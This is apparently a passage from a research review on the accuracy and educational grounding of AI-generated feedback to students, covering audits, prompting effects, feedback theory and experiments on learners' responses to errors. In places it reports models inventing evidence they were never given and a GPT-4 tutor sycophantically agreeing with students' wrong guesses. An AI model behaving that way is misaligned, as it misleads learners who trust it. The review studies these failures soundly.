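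The gap between the models and the instructors in addressing misconceptions may be smaller than it looks. The researchers classified comments by searching for words such as "incorrect" and parts of words such as "confus", so they would have missed corrections worded differently. The models' comments also averaged only 23 to 28 words, compared with 59 for the instructors', which left less room to discuss a misconception. Even so, half of the weakest answers received some praise, which a student could easily take to mean the answer was nearly right.

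### The same request, answered more than once

All of these audits examined one response to each answer, but a generative model may respond differently the next time. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable next token, but its output can still vary. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), which is about customer feedback rather than student work, cites several studies in which identical requests produced different outputs even under settings that should have prevented this.

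Alimardani and Jane measured how much a model's feedback varies between attempts. They took five conversations in which GPT-4 had responded badly to a student, restored each one up to that point, and had GPT-4 and six later OpenAI models each write the next reply three times. They scored every reply out of 5. On one conversation, the best and worst replies from o3-mini differed by 3.5 points. GPT-4.5 scored the same every time on four of the conversations, but its replies to the fifth differed by 2.5 points. The average gap between a model's best and worst replies across the five conversations ranged from 0.4 points for GPT-4o to 1.3 for o1 and o3-mini.

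In the same test, GPT-4o scored on average 2.0 points higher than the original GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 scored 1.9 points higher, which are big improvements on a five-point scale. Only o1-mini did worse overall. Newer models did not do better on every conversation, and Alimardani and Jane conclude that they do not necessarily outperform older ones. Five conversations are too few to settle the matter, and the selection favoured the newer models because the original GPT-4 had already failed on all five.

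The same comparison arose naturally in the Munich exam, where different students gave identical answers to a multiple-choice question. Three of them correctly chose the mean and the median as measures of central tendency but missed the mode. All three messages pointed out the omission. One added only general advice about checking every option, another explained the difference between central tendency and dispersion, and the third defined the mean, the median and the mode. None of the feedback was wrong, but one student got noticeably less help than the other two.

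The verdict stayed the same here while the explanation varied, and research on a different task suggests this may be typical. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put the same 44 questions about a scientific paper to DeepSeek eight times and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average similarity was 0.664 overall and 0.750 for questions about the paper's data and sources. Answers to open-ended questions varied more. If feedback behaves similarly, statements about what a student wrote should be more stable than advice about what to do next.

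### Changing the prompt

Rewording the instructions can alter feedback even more. Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, took 179 answers from a later mock exam in the Munich course and had GPT-4o comment on them in four set-ups:

- the platform's ordinary prompt
- a new zero-shot prompt that described the kinds of help good feedback should contain
- the new prompt with one worked example
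- the prompt and example again, but with a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o

None of the feedback generated with the ordinary prompt helped students monitor their own learning, compared with 77.8% of the feedback from the new zero-shot prompt. Adding an example lowered this to 33.1% and raised the share of messages with personal praise from 12.7% to 72.9%. The researchers think the model may have copied the last sentence of the example, which could be read as praise.

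The 0% figure needs some caution because Ippisch and colleagues limited every response to 300 tokens, which cut off some of the messages written with the ordinary prompt. But the complete messages had no such advice either. A more serious limitation is that the coders recorded only whether each kind of help was present, not whether it was accurate, so the study does not show which prompt leads to fewer errors.

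Fine-tuning cost 14.56 euros, compared with 0.53 euros for the zero-shot set-up, and had no clear advantage. However, the researchers used an unusual kind of fine-tuning, training the model to label pieces of existing feedback and hoping it would then write better feedback itself. The result therefore provides little evidence about models trained on good examples of feedback, or about classifiers that choose among prepared messages.

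### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The audits differ too much for their error rates to show that generated feedback is more reliable in statistics than in law. The three with the clearest counts illustrate these differences.

| Audit | Model | What the model received | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4 | The report and five examples of feedback | Anything the report contradicted or could not confirm | 23.5% of sentences |
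| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4-0613 | The question, correct answer, scoring guidelines and student's answer | Anything that might mislead or confuse a beginner | 6.99% of messages |
| Alimardani and Jane | GPT-4-0613 | The questions, an answer guide and the conversation so far | False or confusing statements, and failures to correct the student | 36.0% of conversations |

The unit of counting alone can reverse the order of the audits' error rates, because a conversation contains several messages and a message usually contains several sentences. The statistics exam audit has the lowest rate, at 6.99% of messages. If each message independently had that chance of containing an error, a student who received 34 messages would have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one. The audit would then have the highest rate when counted per student.

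The definitions only partly overlap. Jia and colleagues would not have counted a failure to notice a student's mistake as a hallucination, though such failures were central to the definition used for SmartTest. They did count the remark about the small font, but Herklotz and colleagues might not have, because it was true and probably would not have confused anyone.

The same coding scheme can give very different results on similar material. In the first Munich exam, 44% of the coded messages explained the underlying concept. In the second, which also used GPT-4 on the same platform, 3.6% did. The exercises were different and the coders may have applied the scheme differently, so it would be risky to attribute the gap to the model.

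Results also depend on who judges the feedback. In the MathEDU study, GPT-4 rated the feedback from o1-mini at 4.70 out of 5, while the three experts gave it an average of 1.82 out of 3. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) used a panel of three models, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate comments on essays for clear language, accuracy and helpfulness. Accuracy and helpfulness accounted for 95% of the disagreements. Human reviewers sided with the dissenting model in 26.2% of the split decisions they reviewed. An error rate from a single automated judge could therefore change considerably with a different judge.

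None of the three audits in the table measured how often teachers make the same mistakes, but Chen and colleagues did compare the overall quality of feedback from people and a model. Nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 commented on students' descriptions of short programs, and three researchers scored the comments from 0 to 10 without knowing their source. o1 averaged 8.50, while the assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, with two of the nine above o1. Feedback from people is therefore not always excellent either, though the scores cover tone and guidance as well as correctness, so they are not error rates.

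These studies tested older models than their publication dates suggest. GPT-4-0613 was more than two years old when Herklotz and colleagues posted their results in November 2025. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education* (Agostini and Picasso, 2026) tested seven models as available in September 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and assessed the form of the feedback rather than its accuracy. *Beyond Score Accuracy* appeared in October 2026 but used models from 2025, including a low-cost "flash-lite" version. All the error rates in the table are for GPT-4, so a school considering a model released in 2026 would need to test that model on its own assignments.

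## What makes feedback theoretically grounded?

A feedback comment can be accurate in every sentence and still judge the work by the wrong idea of good work. The risk is greatest when a course aims at a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as the ability to evaluate evidence or reflect on experience. Researchers call such a quality a construct. They use a theory to define it, and a reader has to infer from the student's words whether it is there.

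Feedback is theoretically grounded when its diagnosis and advice both follow from a stated theory of the subject, of learning or of teaching. The theory defines the construct being assessed, and someone turns that definition into criteria that a reader can look for in the student's work. Evidence from the work for or against each criterion supports a diagnosis, and the advice addresses the weakness diagnosed.

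Narciss (2013), in *Designing and Evaluating Tutoring Feedback Strategies for digital learning environments*, describes feedback as a loop in which someone sets a target level, measures the current level, compares the two and responds to the gap. She argues that teachers and programs need a precise description of the skills a task requires to assess those skills reliably or suggest how to improve them. Such descriptions are harder to write for complex tasks, so an essay is more likely than an arithmetic problem to receive feedback with no clear basis.

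### A true comment that breaks the chain

Trainee teachers often have to write reflectively about their own lessons. *Levels of Reflection*, a University of South Australia guide for students, summarises four levels of such writing that Hatton and Smith distinguished in 1995. Descriptive writing only reports events and does not count as reflection. Descriptive reflection considers events more deeply, though perhaps from a single viewpoint. In dialogic reflection, the writer steps back, thinks over what happened and explores their own part in it. Critical reflection also considers the wider social or historical setting.

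Describing feelings is not enough to raise a text above the lowest level of reflective writing. *A framework for reflective writing*, from the University of the Highlands and Islands (UHI), counts descriptions of feelings as descriptive writing and gives an account of an unsuccessful group discussion as an example. A trainee might write: "On Tuesday I led a discussion about recycling. Two pupils did all the talking and the rest just sat there. I felt embarrassed, and we finished ten minutes early."

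A generative model might respond, "You reflect honestly on your recycling discussion, including how embarrassed you felt. To strengthen the piece, describe the classroom and the pupils' answers in more detail." The comment describes the events accurately, and "reflect honestly" is true in the everyday sense of looking back. But the text contains no reflection in Hatton and Smith's sense, so the praise is unsupported, and following the advice would only make the description longer. An annotator who checked the facts against the trainee's text would probably accept the comment.

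A grounded comment might be: "You report what happened and how you felt. Why might the other pupils have stayed silent? Could the way you asked the question have made it easier for two of them to take over?" Asking for reasons moves the trainee towards descriptive reflection, and asking about their own part moves them towards dialogic reflection.

Ratings suggest that AI-generated feedback can be stronger on factual accuracy than on insight or actionability. *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which language models in different roles comment on learners' reflections. Three trained graders gave the system's comments an average of 4.08 out of 5 for factual correctness, 3.85 for depth of insight and 3.76 for actionability. The differences are small, and the graders did not rate whether the advice followed from a theory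 of reflection.

Some designers start from theory instead. *Moving Beyond Review* (2026) presents Pensée, a tool for reflective writing based on the theory that writers plan, translate their plans into text, and review the result. It offers planning activities to deepen reflection, extracts key concepts to help with drafting, and comments on structure at the end. A system that only comments on finished drafts supports just reviewing.

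### Levels and types of feedback

A theory of reflection defines good reflection, but not what kind of comment will help a student achieve it. For that, designers can turn to theories of feedback. In the best-known one, *The Power of Feedback*, Hattie and Timperley (2007) argue that feedback should close the gap between a student's current understanding and a goal by answering three questions: "Where am I going?", "How am I going?" and "Where to next?" They complain that students often receive comments on spelling, presentation and length when the goal was to create mood in a story. Such comments may all be correct, but they don't help the student create mood.

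Hattie and Timperley also distinguish four levels at which feedback can work:

- The task: whether the work is right or complete. A teacher might tell a student to include more about the Treaty of Versailles.
- The process: how the student does the work. A teacher might suggest a strategy from an earlier lesson.
- Self-regulation: how students monitor and direct their own learning. A teacher might remind a student that they know how an argument should open, and ask them to check their first paragraph.
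- The self: the student as a person, as in "You are a great student".

Hattie and Timperley consider feedback on process and self-regulation powerful for helping students learn deeply. They consider task feedback powerful when it leads students to better strategies, and feedback about the self least effective because it contains little information about the work. Across 12 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others), feedback raised achievement by an average of 0.79 standard deviations. In a larger set of meta-analyses, the average for praise was 0.14. But they also report a stricter meta-analysis, by Kluger and DeNisi, in which the average effect of feedback was 0.38 and 32% of the effects were negative. Many of the studies in that meta-analysis took place outside classrooms.

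Herklotz and colleagues based their coding of the Munich exam feedback on these levels.

Narciss observes in the abstract of her original 2008 chapter that designers often rely more on intuition than on sound psychological principles. She classifies feedback by its content. Three simple types indicate a student's overall performance on a set of tasks, whether a particular answer is right, or what the right answer is. Five elaborated types add information about the task's requirements, the concepts involved, the student's mistakes, how to proceed, or metacognition (monitoring and directing one's own thinking).

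Several kinds of feedback could be accurate for the same answer, so choosing among them takes a theory of what the student needs. If a student writes that cold flows from a spoon into the hand, "incorrect" is feedback on the result, an explanation of conduction addresses a concept, and "you have the direction of flow backwards" addresses a mistake. "Start by comparing the temperatures of your hand and the spoon" tells the student how to proceed, and "how could you check whether cold is a substance?" prompts metacognition.

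### Do models choose the same kinds of feedback as teachers?

Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, adapted Narciss's types to compare models with teachers. Their dataset, FEEDTYPE, contains 1,966 paragraphs from university courses in composition, English as a second language and fiction, each with one teacher's comment. They sorted the comments into seven types:

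- task constraints: what the assignment requires
- concepts: an idea the student needs for the task
- elaboration: a request to develop a point
- clarification: a request to make the meaning clear
- mistakes: errors in grammar, word choice, organisation or logic
- praise: encouragement with no suggested change
- other: anything else, or a mixture

A version of Google's Gemini Flash did most of the sorting. Its labels agreed with the human majority about as well as the human annotators agreed with one another, with a kappa of almost 0.8.

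Six models then commented on the same paragraphs: Mistral 7B and 24B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 70-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Gemini 2 Flash, and LearnLM, which Google trained for education. Each model received the whole essay, the rubric, the draft stage and any earlier feedback. The researchers tried a zero-shot prompt, the same prompt with definitions of the seven types, and a few-shot prompt with definitions and examples.

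In one paragraph, a student listed many of the enthusiasms she shared with her twin, from the musical *Hamilton* to a group of superhero series. The teacher praised the details but asked what central idea they served and who the audience was, both of which the assignment required. Mistral 7B asked for more specific details and personal examples, although the paragraph was already full of both. Gemini correctly pointed out that too many sentences began with "I love", but it did not address the missing central idea.

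Without definitions or examples, Gemini, Qwen and Mistral 7B each used more than half of their comments for elaboration, while the teachers spread theirs more evenly across the types. LearnLM's mix of types was the closest to the teachers'. Adding definitions, with or without examples, made the mix less like the teachers' for five of the six models. That isn't very surprising, because the definitions did not specify when or how often teachers used each type.

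Almousa and colleagues also tested whether the feedback changed between drafts, using the composition course, where one instructor taught both classes. The instructor's use of five types changed significantly at both stages, from first draft to revision and from revision to final draft. Mistral 24B came closest, with three types. These are the percentages for the main types under the zero-shot prompt:

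| Type of comment | Teacher: first, revised, final | Mistral 24B: first, revised, final |
|---|---|---|
| Task constraints | 29.3, 17.2, 6.5 | 2.2, 10.2, 5.1 |
| Elaboration | 23.8, 7.5, 1.1 | 11.0, 33.6, 14.1 |
| Clarification | 8.3, 13.4, 3.2 | 46.9, 30.3, 42.4 |
| Mistakes | 10.7, 23.8, 3.2 | 39.8, 25.4, 38.4 |
| Praise | 26.9, 38.1, 84.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

The test detects whether a share changed, but not whether it rose or fell. Between the first draft and the revision, Mistral 24B's use of four feedback types changed significantly, each in the opposite direction from the teacher's. For example, the teacher shifted from asking for more material to correcting mistakes, while the model did the reverse. It is therefore generous to call the model the closest match to the teacher.

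The teacher also commented differently on essays by stronger and weaker students. Praise made up about 42% of the comments on essays with grades at or above the median and 27% of those on essays below it. Comments on task constraints were less common on the higher-graded essays, at about 18% compared with 30%. No model reproduced either difference. Four models varied one other type of comment with the student's grade, but with 32 tests across the six models, one or two such results could easily occur by chance.

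The instructions put the models at a disadvantage on praise because they called for a single "constructive" comment on the most important issue in the paragraph. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results may not apply to models released in 2026. FEEDTYPE also records only the kind of comment, not whether it was correct, so a model could match the teachers' percentages exactly even if its comments were wrong.

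### Judgements without evidence

*Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* (Wang and Demszky, 2023), an early test of ChatGPT, examined the link between criteria and evidence more directly. Wang and Demszky gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and asked it to score them on seven items from two established observation instruments. These instruments break good teaching down into qualities such as behaviour management and clear mathematical explanation. Trained observers had already scored the same lessons.

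The model's scores barely correlated with the observers' on most items. The best result was 0.35, for behaviour management, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Telling the model what low, middle and high scores meant lowered this to 0.23, and asking it to reason first lowered it to 0.07. The model tended to give an item the same score whatever the lesson, so Wang and Demszky concluded that its scores depended on the item's description and not on the transcript.

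Two experienced mathematics teachers then rated the model's examples of good teaching and missed opportunities. Depending on the instrument, they judged that 22% or 29% misinterpreted the lesson, 35% or 55% were irrelevant to the quality in question, and 51% or 71% offered no insight. Of 36 suggestions for getting pupils to reason more, 82% recommended something the teacher was already doing. In preliminary tests, when a transcript marked a pupil's words as inaudible, the model generated a warning that the pupil might feel ignored. The model is long obsolete, but the same checks would suit a new one.

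Newer models can also invent evidence. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to rate feedback on biology questions as if they were the students who had received it. Some models justified their ratings by stating that the feedback agreed with the teacher's explanation or the textbook, although they had been given neither. The researchers found multiple cases but did not report a rate.

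The instruction to play a student probably encouraged the models to make up the claim "consistent with the textbook", because a real student would have had a teacher and a textbook. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to use a model to check whether feedback is grounded, since the check is supposed to establish that consistency. The models also overrated thoroughness. Furuhashi and colleagues found 92 ratings on which at least two models scored the feedback more than a point above the real students' average, on a three-point scale, and 34 of these were for feedback written to cover everything needed to reach the answer.

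### What a prepared message cannot do

A system that combines a classifier with prepared messages can link its advice to a defined construct from the start. Experts define "descriptive writing", label examples of it and write matching advice, such as "You have described what happened. Now explain why you think it happened, and how someone else might see it." The advice fits if the classifier labels the writing correctly, but how reliably it does so is a separate question.

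But the trainee might think that mentioning embarrassment was reflection, and the prepared message wouldn't explain why it wasn't. A generative model could write: "'I felt embarrassed' describes your reaction, but not what you learned from it. 'The rest just sat there' is how it looked from the front of the room. How might it have looked to one of them?" This feedback quotes the evidence, explains the principle and applies it to the trainee's sentences. The trainee can also check the quotations and disagree, which would be much harder if they received only a label.

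Models sometimes do this well. In a paragraph from FEEDTYPE, a student compared overthinking to a lamp with a dimmer. Gemini 2 Flash referred to the comparison, called the paragraph a little repetitive and abstract, and suggested describing a time when overthinking had affected a decision, because a concrete scenario would be more persuasive. The teacher instead suggested finding the essay's central idea and mapping which parts it needed. That might be the better priority, but the same advice would suit many essays.

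Students often say they can use AI feedback. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) analysed 2,988 student appraisals of AI feedback on their reflective essays, mostly from ChatGPT when its default models were GPT-5 and later GPT-5.1. In 53% of the appraisals, students mentioned usable suggestions or a clear next step. Reports that the AI had misread the essay or misunderstood the task peaked at 19% on one assignment. Yet only 5% of the essays reached dialogic reflection. This doesn't show that the feedback failed, because the assignments may not have called for deeper reflection. But a suggestion can be easy to use without leading students to reflect more deeply.

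A quotation also does not prove that the model based its judgement on the quoted words. The model may have generated "thoughtful reflection" because such praise is common, then selected a sentence to match. A reader who confirms that the quotation is accurate must still decide whether it supports the diagnosis.

### Are teachers the right standard?

FEEDTYPE treats expert teachers' choices as the target. This is a sensible starting point because teachers know their students and assignments, but Hattie and Timperley give reasons not to rely on those choices alone. They cite a close study of 65 teachers in which praise was the most common form of feedback, and they report that weaker students tend to receive more of it. The FEEDTYPE instructor instead praised stronger work more often, so anyone building a model to imitate teachers would have to choose which teachers to imitate.

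The instructor's final-draft comments were 84.9% praise, and one was just "Nice." According to Hattie and Timperley, students learn very little from such a comment, and a model that suggested an improvement might be more useful. But a student who has finished revising may have no use for another correction. Praise for a specific piece of work is better than praise for the person, though Hattie and Timperley expect its effect to be limited too.

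Using teachers as the standard can also remove part of the theory. Almousa and colleagues left out Narciss's metacognitive type because it rarely appeared in the teachers' comments, but that type is close to what Hattie and Timperley call self-regulation, one of the levels they value most. AI feedback that prompts students to check their own work against the criteria would get no credit for it in FEEDTYPE, and would look less like a teacher's.

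A stated theory makes it possible to check whether advice follows from a diagnosis, but not whether the advice works. Narciss reports that some studies of elaborated feedback found benefits, while others found no effect or even harm. To test whether feedback works, Narciss recommends measuring what students do next, such as how many errors they correct, how many attempts they need, and whether they can still do the task later without help.

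## Do learners notice wrong feedback, and does it harm them?

At the Learning @ Scale conference in July 2025, two research teams presented experiments that deliberately gave learners false information from an AI system. In one, learners whose feedback always contained errors still learned more than learners who got no feedback. In the other, errors roughly halved learners' scores on practice problems. Because the researchers planted or selected the errors themselves, the results are mainly about how people respond to errors, and they will become outdated more slowly than the error rates of particular models.

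### Two experiments with deliberate errors

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the messages. The fourth received no feedback. Learning gain was the difference between learners' scores on the same test questions before and after each lesson.

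Learners given accurate feedback and learners given entirely faulty feedback both gained significantly more than those given none, but learners whose feedback was 50% faulty did not. The group with entirely faulty feedback also took longer and was more confused than the group without feedback. The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners rated it. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners given entirely faulty feedback noticed the errors and thought harder about the mathematics as a result.

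The extended abstract of *When LLMs Hallucinate* is inconsistent about whether learners found the faulty feedback useful. It says in one place that the 100% group rated its feedback as more useful than the 0% and 50% groups did, and in another that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased. The second statement fits the low accuracy ratings better and also fits the paper's conclusion that impressions are a poor guide to learning, so the first may be a slip. Given this conflict, the usefulness ratings are not good evidence either way.

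Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, used it as they liked while they worked through practice problems, and they also had an online textbook and a search engine. They could report a problem with any response by clicking a button under it, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

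Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a summary from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. Some checked a response only when it conflicted with what they already believed, which does little to protect a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

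### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the errors in the mathematics experiment were easier to notice. Learners in the 100% group received faulty feedback on problem after problem, and a few bad messages might have made them suspicious of the rest. Li and colleagues, by contrast, designed each error to fit the topic. The lower accuracy ratings in the 100% group support this explanation. The extra time is weaker evidence, because learners who were merely confused would also have taken longer.

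Some research suggests that students can learn from mistakes in the material. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites research in which students understood a concept better after studying and correcting faulty solutions. But such exercises usually include a notice that there is a mistake to find, which ordinary feedback lacks.

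The result for the 50% group could mean that a mixture of true and false messages is harder to deal with than only false ones, or it could be chance. With about 63 learners in each group, a modest benefit could easily be missed, and the extended abstract does not report that the 50% group did significantly worse than the 100% group. The question matters because real feedback is mostly right. In the Munich statistics exam, about 7% of messages contained an error. Occasional errors would do less total damage than constant ones, but the correct messages around them would give students no reason to be suspicious.

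Another difference is that the scores of 25% to 30% come from practice, when participants could copy the chatbot's mistakes into their answers, while Steinbach and colleagues tested learners after the lesson. This cannot explain the whole gap in results, because Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, which is people's belief in their own ability. The mathematics test also repeated the same questions, so it doesn't show whether the 100% group could have solved new ones.

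The 15% figure probably understates how often people noticed something wrong. In an earlier experiment with a similar reporting button, 17 of 36 participants admitted not reporting every error they noticed. Unlike the chatbot study, that experiment paid no bonus for reports, so the gap between errors noticed and errors reported may have been smaller in the chatbot study. But even if participants in the chatbot study noticed twice as many errors as they reported, they still missed most of the errors.

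In the mathematics study, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback, but the feedback's effect on learning did not differ significantly with prior knowledge. In the statistics study, participants who knew less had larger drops in their practice scores. The two samples may have started with different levels of knowledge, but these can't be compared directly because the samples took different tests.

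Access to the correct answer is another possible reason. Tutoring platforms normally tell learners whether their answer is right, which could expose a bad explanation. It is unclear from the extended abstract of the mathematics experiment whether its platform did this. In the statistics study, the correct information was in the textbook, but participants had to decide to look for it. In the earlier experiment with the reporting button, the correct answers were on the same screen as the faulty feedback.

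### When software accepts a wrong answer

In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) recruited students from an introductory computing course at the University of Illinois. The students described short pieces of Python code in plain English, and a small statistical classifier marked each description right or wrong based on its words and word pairs. The classifier was about 87% accurate, similar to the course's teaching assistants. Students also saw model answers, whether they were marked right or wrong.

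To make sure that students encountered mistakes, the researchers set the program to mark two of the problems right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote. Afterwards the students answered altered versions of the same problems, with a "less than" sign changed to "greater than", for example. The analysis covered 36 students who completed an online survey and 29 who explained their thinking in interviews. The researchers then estimated how likely students were to answer the altered version correctly:

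| First answer | Program's verdict | Later success, survey | Later success, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 16.3% | 28.8% |
| Right | Right | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 36.3% | 61.7% |

When the program accepted a wrong answer, it harmed students in both settings, even with model answers on the screen. In the survey, students recognised their mistake about 75% of the time when the program marked their answer wrong, but only 20% of the time when it marked their answer right. One reason is that they barely read the feedback, spending an average of 4.8 seconds on it after a correct rejection and 1.4 seconds less after a false acceptance. One interviewee said that without reading the model answers, they would have thought, "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

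Reading the model answers often didn't help either. Some students decided that their own incorrect description of the code was similar enough to the model answer. Even after Li, Hsu and colleagues accounted for reading time, students were less likely to admit a mistake that the program had accepted. In 55 of the 91 cases where a student got the later problem wrong after a false acceptance, the student repeated the original mistake or made additional ones.

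Rejecting a correct answer had no significant effect in the interviews, perhaps because explaining their reasoning helped students hold on to it. In the survey, it lowered later success by about 31 percentage points, more than a false acceptance did, although this estimate rests on only 19 cases. Across both settings, 23 students answered the altered problem incorrectly after a false rejection, but all but one of their answers still reflected a correct understanding of the code. The students had mostly reworded a good description until it was too vague. One left out "from list x", a detail the course required.

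A classifier caused this harm, not a generative model. If software marks "cold flows into my hand" as correct, the student has little reason to read the explanation of conduction below, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Generative models also accept wrong answers. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (2026) tested seven feedback systems based on language models on 10,836 pairs of solutions and feedback in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The systems were almost always right about the best steps, but they too often accepted incorrect solutions and rejected valid but inefficient ones. The benchmark did not measure the systems' effect on learners.

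### Faults that do not exist

Generated feedback can also describe faults in work that has none. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025) asked 11 first-year computing students at the University of Barcelona to judge feedback from GPT-4 Turbo on four short programs. One program correctly compressed text by counting repeated letters, so that AAABB became A3B2. The feedback listed problems with it anyway, and six of the ten students who responded believed them. Those six rated the feedback 3.7 out of 5 for usefulness on average.

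A second program did contain errors, but the feedback identified the wrong ones, and three of nine students accepted it. Students also made the opposite mistake, with five of ten rejecting feedback that had correctly found some of the errors in a third program. All 11 judged the feedback on the simplest program correctly. On the other three, they were right in 15 of 29 cases, about as often as if they had guessed.

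Many of the students who judged the feedback correctly had run the code to check it. Others went by appearances, and some thought bad feedback seemed "perfect" or distrusted feedback because it included no code. The sample is very small, and the students were judging feedback on programs supplied by the researchers rather than on something they had just written. But false feedback is easier to detect in programming than in essay writing, because students can run code to check it.

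### Who is most affected

In the statistics study, participants with less chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell more among women and participants who knew less about statistics, so the people who reported the fewest errors were not necessarily those whose scores fell most. Stevens News doesn't give the sizes of these differences. It reports that Li advises teachers to consider holding such chatbots back until students have learned the basics.

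The Illinois results complicate that advice. In the survey, students who expected an A in the course lost more from a false acceptance than weaker students did. Their estimated success rate on the later problem fell from 45% to 19%, compared with a fall from 24% to 11% for the weaker students. Both rates fell by more than half, so the stronger students' larger drop was mainly due to their higher starting rate. But they were also less likely to notice that the program had wrongly accepted their answer (18% compared with 28%), possibly because they were more confident in it and so less inclined to question the acceptance. Knowing the subject may still help students catch a false explanation.

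For the weakest students, noticing the error may not be enough. One interviewee answered every problem incorrectly and agreed with the program by default because they could not tell whether it was right. This student struggled to understand the model answers and would have preferred to talk the problem through with a tutor.

### Do warnings help?

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a stronger version in a Canadian university course on databases in spring 2024. The 199 students answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answers with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended every response with a reminder to check its accuracy.

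The tutor handled this one-mark question badly, and students' scores on it fell by an average of 0.10 marks, but their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. The researchers blame part of the problem on sycophancy, because students tended to ask things like "is option c correct?" and the model tended to agree.

Students who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 marks on average, compared with 0.14 for the others. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers on this basis, but the evidence is weak. If disclaimers had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time. The students who saw them also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, which might mean they explained their questions more carefully. Another group read the tutor's full instructions before using it, and this made no significant difference to their scores, although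 their confidence rose less.

A warning about errors can also change learners' behaviour when there are no errors. Nagashima and colleagues ran an experiment with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo, using a mathematics tutor with a cartoon fox called Maddox. All of Maddox's hints were prewritten and contained no errors. Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The rest read only that they should pay attention to its messages.

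The warned pupils asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the other pupils. Error rates and time per step did not differ significantly. Nagashima and colleagues think the warning may have made pupils more reflective, or less sure of themselves. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since asking an unreliable source for more hints is an odd way to check it. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test, so the effect on learning is unknown.

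Changing the chatbot's own responses has had mixed results too. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the statistics study, tested shorter responses and responses that always expressed uncertainty. Shorter responses helped learners detect more errors in logic but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. Constant uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt incorrect responses, but its effects on learning were mixed.

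If every response sounds unsure, learners can't tell which ones to doubt and may discount the good ones too. Sounding unsure would be a more useful signal if the chatbot did it mainly when it was likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the signal needs to be more credible, and that learners who stop relying on the chatbot need some other way to stay engaged.

### When generated feedback helps

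Several experiments have found that people learn from AI-generated feedback. In an early experiment, *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), participants practised school mathematics and then solved similar problems without help. Those who had read explanations from a language model did better than those who had seen only the correct answers.

The benefits are often inconsistent. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, studied 885 college students training as tutors. In some lessons, the trainees could request feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo on how they would respond to a pupil. Keener trainees were more likely to ask for it. After adjusting for this, the researchers found a significant benefit in two of the seven lessons (0.28 and 0.33 standard deviations).

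Newer systems have done well under close supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five UK schools. It compared prewritten hints, human tutors, and Google's LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message it wrote. Pupils correctly answered the first question of the next topic 56.2% of the time after a hint, 60.7% after a human tutor and 66.2% after LearnLM. LearnLM's advantage over hints is clear, but its advantage over human tutors is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

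The tutors found factual errors in only five of the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted. The model's prompt included an explanation of the misconception behind the pupil's wrong answer, so the trial tested how well it could teach once someone else had made the diagnosis.

Accurate help can also hold students back if it does the work for them. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes a trial in which school students with an unrestricted chatbot learned less than those without one. Students whose GPT-4 tutor gave hints instead of answers avoided this loss, but they learned no more than classmates who had a textbook and notes.

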